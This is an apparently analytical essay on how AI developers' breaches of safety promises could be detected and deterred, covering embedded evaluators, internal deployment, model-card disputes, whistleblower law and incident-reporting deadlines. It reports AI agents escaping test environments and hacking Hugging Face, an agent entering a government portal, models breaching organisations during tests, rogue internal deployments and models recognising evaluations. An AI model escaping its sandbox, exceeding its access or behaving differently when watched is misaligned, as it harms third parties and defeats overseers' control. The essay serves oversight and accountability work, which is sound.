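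Rivals Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed for the purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. They tested only public models, and both companies had released newer ones by the time they published the results on 27 August. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants rivals to go further and test each other's models before release. That would give a rival the evidence directly, but it would also show the rival an unreleased product.

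### Testing before release

Outside testers who see a model before release usually have little time with it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures how much models know about dangerous biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

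Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. No law requires outside evaluations, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

A few days of testing may be enough to find an obvious danger, but finding nothing in that time is weak evidence that a model is safe. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. An outside tester could therefore notice nothing wrong with a model whose developer had skipped most of its own tests.

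Outside testers are much better placed to detect a breach of a promise made to them. SecureBio knew as soon as the time ran out that it had received four days instead of five, without having to infer anything from the model's behaviour, and it said so in a public disclosure. If developers promised each outside tester 20 business days before every release, and testers were free to report any shortfall at once, rivals could learn of a breach on release day. The UK's AI Safety Institute was in a similar position after the Bletchley summit, except that the promise it had received set no date.

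None of this helps if the developer never releases the model, or uses it internally for a long time first.

### Models that only insiders use

OpenAI's Astra gives a rough idea of how long that time can be. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, so its staff had been working with Astra for at least 27 days before the release, and probably longer.

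Fudenberg and Koh cite METR for the gap between public and internal capabilities, which they model as a deployment lag. METR has done the most to assess companies' internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

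METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. If staff can overlook a deployment on their own computers, rivals are very unlikely to notice it.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments also suit promises about internal deployment better, since a developer can't delay them by delaying a release. But the pilot would have been slow to expose a breach. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the pilot's report to 19 May, 64 days after the window closed.

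METR tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026. Suppose it opens on 1 December and takes as long as the pilot. A developer that started using an untested model on 17 March would have 259 days before the assessors arrived and 351 before their report came out. If assessments opened every three months instead, the longest delay would be about five months, most of it spent doing the work and publishing it. If the assessors could alert rivals when each assessment window closed, the delay would fall to about three months.

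The pilot's terms would also have made it hard for rivals to act on the report. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, so the report might have disclosed a finding without naming the company. They could also leave silently any time before they approved the release of any private information, so rivals could not have distinguished a company that withdrew to hide a breach from one that never took part. METR could fix this second problem by publishing the list of participants in advance. It acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

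### The embedded-evaluator pledges

An embedded evaluator could in principle remove most of the wait between assessments. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

Anthropic chose its first partner within a week. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic announced a deal with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September, and that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators be "meaningfully independent"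 and have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

The most extensive access so far went to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms:

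- Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the withheld information.

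These terms should let METR see whether Anthropic's staff are using a model before its promised tests are complete. If a developer gave an untested model to a few chosen customers, the ban on customer data could make that harder to detect, but METR might still find the decision in other records.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. If an evaluator in that tier found a breach, Anthropic could keep the finding from its rivals.

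OpenAI took two months to announce its programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.

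All four tasks are about how models behave or how well safeguards work. As ITPro describes them, none involves checking whether OpenAI finishes its promised tests before it deploys a model. An assessor might still notice a missing test, especially Transluce, whose staff will read the records of past tests. But assessors can choose only questions that they can investigate with the access OpenAI gives them.

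Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about those limits. Transluce staff were to have six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access.

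The limits on publication matter even more for detecting a breach. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce discovered in its first week that OpenAI had skipped the promised tests on an internal model, the committee could learn of it promptly, but OpenAI's rivals might not find out until the model's release.

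### Who can talk to whom

Detecting a shortcut in internal deployment depends heavily on talking with staff, since the people using a model know it is in use. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

OpenAI's rules are tighter. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees who contact its assessors but are not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors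 can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also noted that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Limiting assessors to a short list of approved contacts could greatly slow detection. Suppose 50 employees know that their team is using an untested model, and each has a 2% chance of mentioning it to an assessor in a given month. The chance that at least one mentions it within a month is 64% if the assessors can talk freely to all 50, but 10% if they can talk to only five. The real difference could be larger, because the employees most worried about a breach may be the least willing to speak once the company knows about the conversation.

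Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and may well have met its obligations under the White House accord, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge. Both judgements seem right. The accord asks only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, whereas the pledge implied that someone would have enough access to notice a breach nobody had asked them to look for.

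The table compares the kinds of outside check that developers have accepted so far.

| Who checks | What they can see | How often | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI at OpenAI | Early versions of some products, then the released versions | Around releases, with some continuing work | OpenAI, which described the July 2025 findings publicly that September |
| SecureBio, before Astra's release | How the model behaves on biology | Four business days | OpenAI, and the public through its own disclosure |
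| METR's pilot at four companies | The best internal models and private information about their use | Once, with a repeat planned | The public, apart from what companies redact or anonymise |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Continuously | The public, apart from narrow redactions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | One six-week pilot | The public about released models; a board committee about everything |

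None of these arrangements provides for telling rivals directly, so rivals would have to wait for publication. Even the METR team inside Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements, and Clubic reports that other METR researchers cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means that METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI gives neither company assurance about the other. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, says that evaluations still lack, among other things, channels for reporting failed safety checks to relevant outsiders.

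Publication also takes time. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, between seven and 14 weeks after the report, depending on when in August Anthropic issued it. Careful reviews may need that long, but a notice that a company had started using a model before finishing its tests would need only a few sentences, and an agreement could require one within days.

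Evaluators may also hesitate to publish bad news about a company whose cooperation they need. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it says that its need for good working relationships affected its pilot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which a rival needs when deciding whether to keep its own promise.

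### How long developers took to notice their own accidents

The 2026 incidents are the best evidence of how quickly developers learn what their own systems are doing. They were accidents, and nobody has proved that any was a defection.

| Incident | Start | What happened later | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July | 5 |
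| | | OpenAI attributes it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 |
| | | METR publishes an independent investigation on 26 August | 46 |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learns of it on 10 September | 84 |
| Claude models breach three organisations during tests | Tests dating back to April | Anthropic discloses the breaches on 30 July | Up to 120 |

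The attack on Hugging Face came to light quickly because Hugging Face had the skill to notice it. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. Yet OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment. If so, the first trace appeared well before 11 July, and the nine days in the table understate how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening.

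OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These changes should help OpenAI notice accidents sooner, but its rivals will benefit only if OpenAI tells them about the accidents.

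The Australian government took far longer to learn of the Medicare case, and for 84 days did not know that an AI agent had been inside its portal. The Anthropic cases, described in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, arose from misconfigured tests. Anthropic disclosed them up to four months after the earliest test.

The table covers only a few cases that became public. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The number came from an investigation that used subpoenas, which rival companies can't issue. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Another company with a low public count may therefore control its agents well,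 monitor them poorly or choose not to disclose incidents.

A rival would probably take longer than this to detect a deliberate breach. OpenAI had its agents' records and, once Hugging Face told it of the attack, a strong reason to find out what had happened. A rival would not have had the records or the right to demand them. If a developer quietly used an untested model to write its own software, no outside victim would raise the alarm.

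However, a deliberate breach is easier to detect in one respect, because the people who decide on it know about it from the first day. The attack on Hugging Face could go on without anyone at OpenAI knowing. If a company decides to skip tests, an evaluator who can talk freely to the people who know might hear of it within weeks, even if no computer system raises an alarm.

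## Detecting shortcuts in disclosure

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a developer's training and deployment from its own model cards and safety frameworks. A developer can break a promise to publish these documents by releasing one late or not at all. It can also publish on time but leave out something it promised to include, or include something untrue.

Anyone who knows about the promise can check the developer's website for a missing document, but detecting a false statement requires comparing it with what happened inside the company. Suppose a model card reports that a model never tried to evade monitoring in 500 tests, when it tried in 12 of them. Outside testers might later catch the released model doing so, but the developer could reply that it had run different tests. The false statement could then stand for years, until an employee spoke up or someone obtained the test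 records.

Some omissions are much easier to spot than others. Readers can notice that a promised chapter on biological weapons is missing, but if the chapter is published, they can't tell that it leaves out the one test the model failed.

### Missing and incomplete documents

The table lists five disputes. The complaint dates are those of press reports, and some of the complaints began a few days earlier.

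| Promise | Due | Complaint | Company's reply | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (release) | 9 April 2025 | A report was "forthcoming" | Model card on 16 April 2025 |
| xAI: a final safety framework | 10 May 2025 | 13 May 2025 | None at the time | Framework in August 2025 |
| xAI: disclosure of Grok 4's capabilities and risks | 9 July 2025 (release) | 17 July 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities | Model card in August 2025 |
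| OpenAI: extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk | 5 February 2026 (release of GPT-5.3-Codex) | 10 February 2026 | The rule did not apply to this model | None, as OpenAI denies a breach |
| OpenAI: a risk tier for each new model in four categories | June 2026 (GPT-5.6 preview) | 14 September 2026 | "Confident" that it complied with the law | None by the date of the complaint |

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release. The newsletter Transformer objected that, without a model card, outsiders did not know whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

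Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after releasing the model. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an expert who called the card "meager", so the complaint had shifted from lateness to content. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Fortune (2025) reported that in late August British lawmakers were still accusing Google of a breach of trust, and Google still maintained that it was keeping its Seoul commitments.

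The Google dispute is partly about when the report was due. If a developer can postpone the full report by calling a release a "preview", it can set its own deadline. A clearer rule would require the report on the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model. Google seems to have become faster since the dispute. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3 Pro's card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model, so the card came out no later than the model.

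xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, noticed when the deadline passed, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI was about three months late with the framework. In an update dated 30 December, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with California's new AI safety law.

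California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so promises in a framework are now legally binding in the state. The law also forbids misleading statements about whether developers follow their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims.

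The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 within five days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. OpenAI treated this coding model as its first with high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found this model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

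OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release rather than in the accompanying safety report. So the watchdog detected a possible breach very quickly, but a rival would still have had to decide which reading was right.

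OpenAI's own disclosures made the dispute over safeguards possible, because critics could compare the risk level it had announced with the safeguards it described. A developer that published less would have given critics less to complain about, so the number of public complaints is a poor measure of how often companies break their promises.

The most recent case took longer to surface. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mentioned no tiers.

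OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. The missing tiers do not prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments, because it could have done them without publishing them.

The press report came 11 to 15 weeks after the first of these releases, depending on which day in June OpenAI released the preview. The complaints about entirely missing documents appeared within 15 days. Anyone could have found the missing tiers on the day of the release, but only by comparing a long system card with another long document and knowing what to look for.

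No case in the table involves a model card that someone has proved false. Developers' cards may be accurate, or nobody may have been able to check them. A list of known cases makes detection look faster than it is, because the breaches that take longest to detect are the least likely to be on it.

### Why scorecards are slow

Several groups have checked systematically whether companies keep their promises. The sixteen Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Eight days after the summit, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. By December, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of developers with published frameworks included ten of the sixteen. It omitted IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute.

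*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the earlier promises. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scores sixteen companies on each. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

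| Who checked | What they checked | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Replies from six of the first seven White House signatories | Progress on red-teaming and watermarking, less on sharing information and public reporting | Once, in 2024 |
| The Midas Project | Sixteen Seoul signatories | Most fell short on at least one part | Report in February 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues | Sixteen White House signatories, 30 indicators each | Average of 53% | Once, with evidence up to December 2024 |
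| METR | Which developers had published frameworks | Twelve | Several editions, including December 2025 |

The companies had promised to publish details for only one of the eight commitments, so a company with a low score in this study may have kept others without saying so. Wang and colleagues also used only information that the companies had released, so a company that falsely claimed to have tested its model would get the same point as one that had tested it.

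Two researchers separately scored every company from the same documents, and their answers matched in 363 of 480 cases (76%). They settled the rest with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A rival that relied on one person's reading would run quite a high risk of a false alarm.

At least seven months passed between the last evidence in December 2024 and publication in August 2025. If someone repeated the exercise every year at the same pace, a breach that began the day before the cutoff would become public about seven months later, but one that began two days later would not appear until the next edition, about 19 months after it began. A developer that knew the schedule could time a breach to get the longer delay.

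Even if the scorers published their results on the day of the cutoff, a breach that began just after the previous cutoff would go undetected for a year. A yearly scorecard can catch some breaches sooner, but it cannot guarantee a shorter delay. It also misses documents that are published late but before the cutoff. Google's 22-day delay, for example, would not affect a score based on what was available at the end of the year.

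Keeping a list of due dates and checking each one when it arrives is a quicker and cheaper way to catch missing documents than a yearly scorecard. Yearly scorecards are better suited to slow-moving questions, such as whether a company is giving its safety staff enough resources. Wang and colleagues also suggest making companies do more of the work, for example by having them publish a report, six months after signing an agreement, on what they have done to keep each promise.

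### Checking whether a document is true

An auditor can pick a result from a model card and ask for the records behind it, which can show that the result was invented or altered. The auditor can also pick a test from the developer's records and look for it in the card, which can expose an omission. Financial auditors do both, because checking only what a company reported cannot reveal what it left out.

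Suppose a developer runs 200 tests and omits ten failed ones from the card. Checking all 190 published results would not reveal the omission, because each result is accurate. But an auditor who picks 40 of the 200 tests at random from the developer's log has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing ten.

The developer could cheat by running some tests outside the log. This would be harder if its systems automatically recorded every use of the model, or if it had to register each test before running it. An auditor could then ask about any registered test that had no result. The auditor would also have to distinguish results the developer had promised to publish from those it could legitimately keep secret, such as instructions for a cyberattack.

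All this requires access to the records, which can be hard to get, as recent events in California show. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged risk-taking, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

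The lawsuit's allegation of false safety assurances is much more serious than a charge of publishing a model card late, and no court has ruled on it. If it is true, the assurances went uncorrected until Hugging Face noticed the attack. The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a misleading safety statement may have legal consequences even if the agreement behind it has none.

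California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. When he sued, at least 47 days after the subpoena, he said the company had handed over only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta and published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack.

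Whoever is right, a state with legal powers lacked the records it wanted after nearly seven weeks. The parties to a voluntary agreement could get records faster by settling the terms of access in advance. For example, each developer could promise to give its auditor any requested test record within five working days. If a record did not arrive, the auditor could report that immediately, without proving that the model card was false. A developer whose model card was false would then have to either reveal that or openly break its promise of access.

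### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal a false statement without waiting for an audit, if they can do so safely. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

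These rules do not protect an employee who tells a rival developer about a false model card. An employee could report the card to the state the day it is published, but rivals might not hear about it for months. When Nolan asked about the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

SB 53 covers a breach of the company's published framework because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks. It covers a breach of the White House accord only if the company wrote the same promise into its framework, or if an employee can show that the breach endangered the public or broke another part of the law.

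European law goes further in one respect, because it can protect people who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, can protect them if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if the whistleblowers have reason to believe the danger is imminent. Three months is longer than many of the limits worked out earlier, but the information can at least reach rivals legally.

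Three older cases give an idea of how long insiders take to come forward:

- OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 12 July the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had squeezed safety testing into a single week. This took 60 days.
- OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI more capable than humans. In May 2024 Fortune reported, from people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. This took about ten months from the promise.
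- Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, told the New York Times about it in June 2024. Microsoft first denied the account and then confirmed it. This took at least 17 months.

None of these cases involves a false model card, and three are too few for a reliable average. They also predate SB 53, and until May 2024 OpenAI made many departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, so employees may well speak sooner now. But the cases show that a secret can last more than a year even when many people at a company know it. Other secrets from that period may never have come out.

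### Legal deadlines

Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The table compares three of them with the annual audits that Illinois will require.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
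| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | For developers that have signed the code |
| Illinois law | The calendar | One audit a year | From 2028 |

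The three reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, which could take months. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March and the developer discovers it on 1 June. The developer would have to report it to California by 16 June, 107 days after it happened. New York's deadline would be 4 June, 95 days after the incident. New York allows four-fifths less time for reporting than California, but this would shorten the total delay by only about a ninth.

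A developer can also keep a disclosure deadline from starting by not looking very hard for incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. This requirement would address the larger part of the delay, provided someone checked that the monitoring worked.

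The reporting rules cover only some incidents. Under SB 53, for instance, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Skipping a promised test or leaving a failure out of a model card would not normally count as an incident.

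SB 53's separate deadlines for documents are more useful for detecting shortcuts in disclosure. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and must publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Large developers must also give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

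Rivals may learn nothing from a report to a government, even a prompt one. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Rivals might learn from the summary that someone had a serious incident, but not which company. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may encourage developers to report honestly, but rivals still face a delay in detection.

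Unlike incident reports, audits could test whether a document is true. But an annual audit has the same weakness as a yearly scorecard, since a false model card could go unchecked for a year. In Illinois, the first required audit would come more than a year after the publication of a false card in December 2026. California legislators removed a plan for annual outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they had weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

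Without waiting for the law, developers could ask the auditors they are due to hire under the White House accord to compare each new model card with the test log within 30 days of release. They could also allow the auditors to tell the other signatories immediately about any mismatch.

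## From detection to response

If an auditor tells every signatory within 30 days that a rival has published a false model card, the rival still loses nothing unless somebody acts. The Midas Project took only about a week to report that most of the Seoul signatories had fallen short of their promise on safety frameworks, but they faced no penalty, and some were still missing from METR's list ten months later.

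Let ρ be the chance that rivals respond to a breach they know about. With the yearly payoffs used earlier, defection is then worth [T − ρ(T − R)e^(−r(D + ℓ))]/r, and compliance pays if

**ρ ≥ [(T − C)/(T − R)] × e^(r(D + ℓ))**

The table uses the main example, in which the contest lasts about a year on average.

| Total delay in detection and response | Least chance of a response that deters |
|---|---|
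| None | 50% |
| 1 month | 55% |
| 3 months | 66% |
| 6 months | 87% |
| 7.6 months | 100% |

Faster detection can make up for some doubt about whether rivals will respond, but if they are less than 50% likely to respond, even instant detection fails to deter defection.

The response also has to be large enough. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a defector that loses less than 2, or 40% of what it earns by cheating, is still better off than if it had kept its word, however quickly the response comes. If a tenth of its customers left and its payoff fell by a tenth, it would still get 4.5, compared with 3 for keeping its word.

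### Who could respond, and at what cost

Rivals can decide to resume racing within days, but the decision takes months to have much effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest that takes 18 months if each lab spends half its computing power on research. Raising that share to the maximum of 95% shortens the contest by only 3.4 months. Racing to punish a defector also ends the agreement that the rivals wanted to protect and brings back the danger it was meant to reduce.

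Customers can punish a company more safely, but they may not want to, because skipping tests may give it the better product for a while. Investors have a similar conflict, since a breach that gives the company a lead may raise the value of their shares. They are more likely to sell if the breach exposes the company to lawsuits or if the company lied to them in a prospectus.

Partners can stop sharing information with a defector the same day. If they withhold commercial help, they lose whatever they were getting in return. If they withhold warnings about security flaws or dangerous behaviour, they make a careless company more dangerous.

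A government can impose penalties that rivals can't, and it can order a company to restore its safeguards. But governments respond slowly. California sued OpenAI 119 days after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a lawsuit only begins the legal response. In most places a government also can't act unless the company has broken a law, and breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal.

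In the table, the 119 days come from the California case and the other times are rough guesses.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to those who respond | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals resume racing | Months | High, as they lose the agreement too | Severe harm |
| Customers leave | Days, or until a contract ends | A worse or less convenient product | Little harm |
| Investors leave | Days for traded shares, otherwise the next funding round | Possible loss of profit | Little harm |
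| Partners withhold information | Same day | Loss of what they got in return | Harmful if they withhold safety findings |
| A government steps in | At least 119 days in the California case | Low for rivals | Can restore the safeguards |

The milder responses would probably have to be combined to reduce a defector's payoff by 40%. Racing is the only response within rivals' control that is clearly severe enough, but a company that takes the danger seriously will hesitate to use it.

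### What companies have said they will do

Some companies have published clauses on how they would react to a less careful rival. OpenAI's is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

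If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises to do four things first:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

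OpenAI describes this as a response to shifts in the frontier landscape. The reasoning seems to be that OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less of the total harm once a rival has released something dangerous.

The clause resembles a trigger strategy, because a rival's conduct sets it off and OpenAI commits to checking the evidence. But it would be a weak deterrent. It applies only after a release, so a rival could train a dangerous model or use it internally for months without triggering the clause. It also applies to companies that never promised anything. The last two conditions limit how much OpenAI can relax its safeguards, which is good for safety but means the rival has little to fear. None of the four conditions covers what happens if the rival later adds the missing safeguards, so the rival has no clear way to get OpenAI to restore its own.

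Retaliation might do little harm to a rival that breaches an agreement. Suppose OpenAI responded by dropping its new monitoring and using the extra computing power, about 20%, for research. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so OpenAI would speed up by at most 10%. Everyone would also be exposed to a less closely monitored OpenAI.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework more broadly, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance. If that is right, a threat to relax the framework is even weaker.

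Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones, on the grounds that precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations take them. This gives Google an exit option but doesn't specify what counts as a breach or how Google would respond, so a rival can't tell which conduct would lead Google to stop cooperating.

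Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Avoiding a slowdown is a common reason in the industry. Gan cites Amodei for the objection that by slowing down, a lab may lose commercial leadership to a rival.

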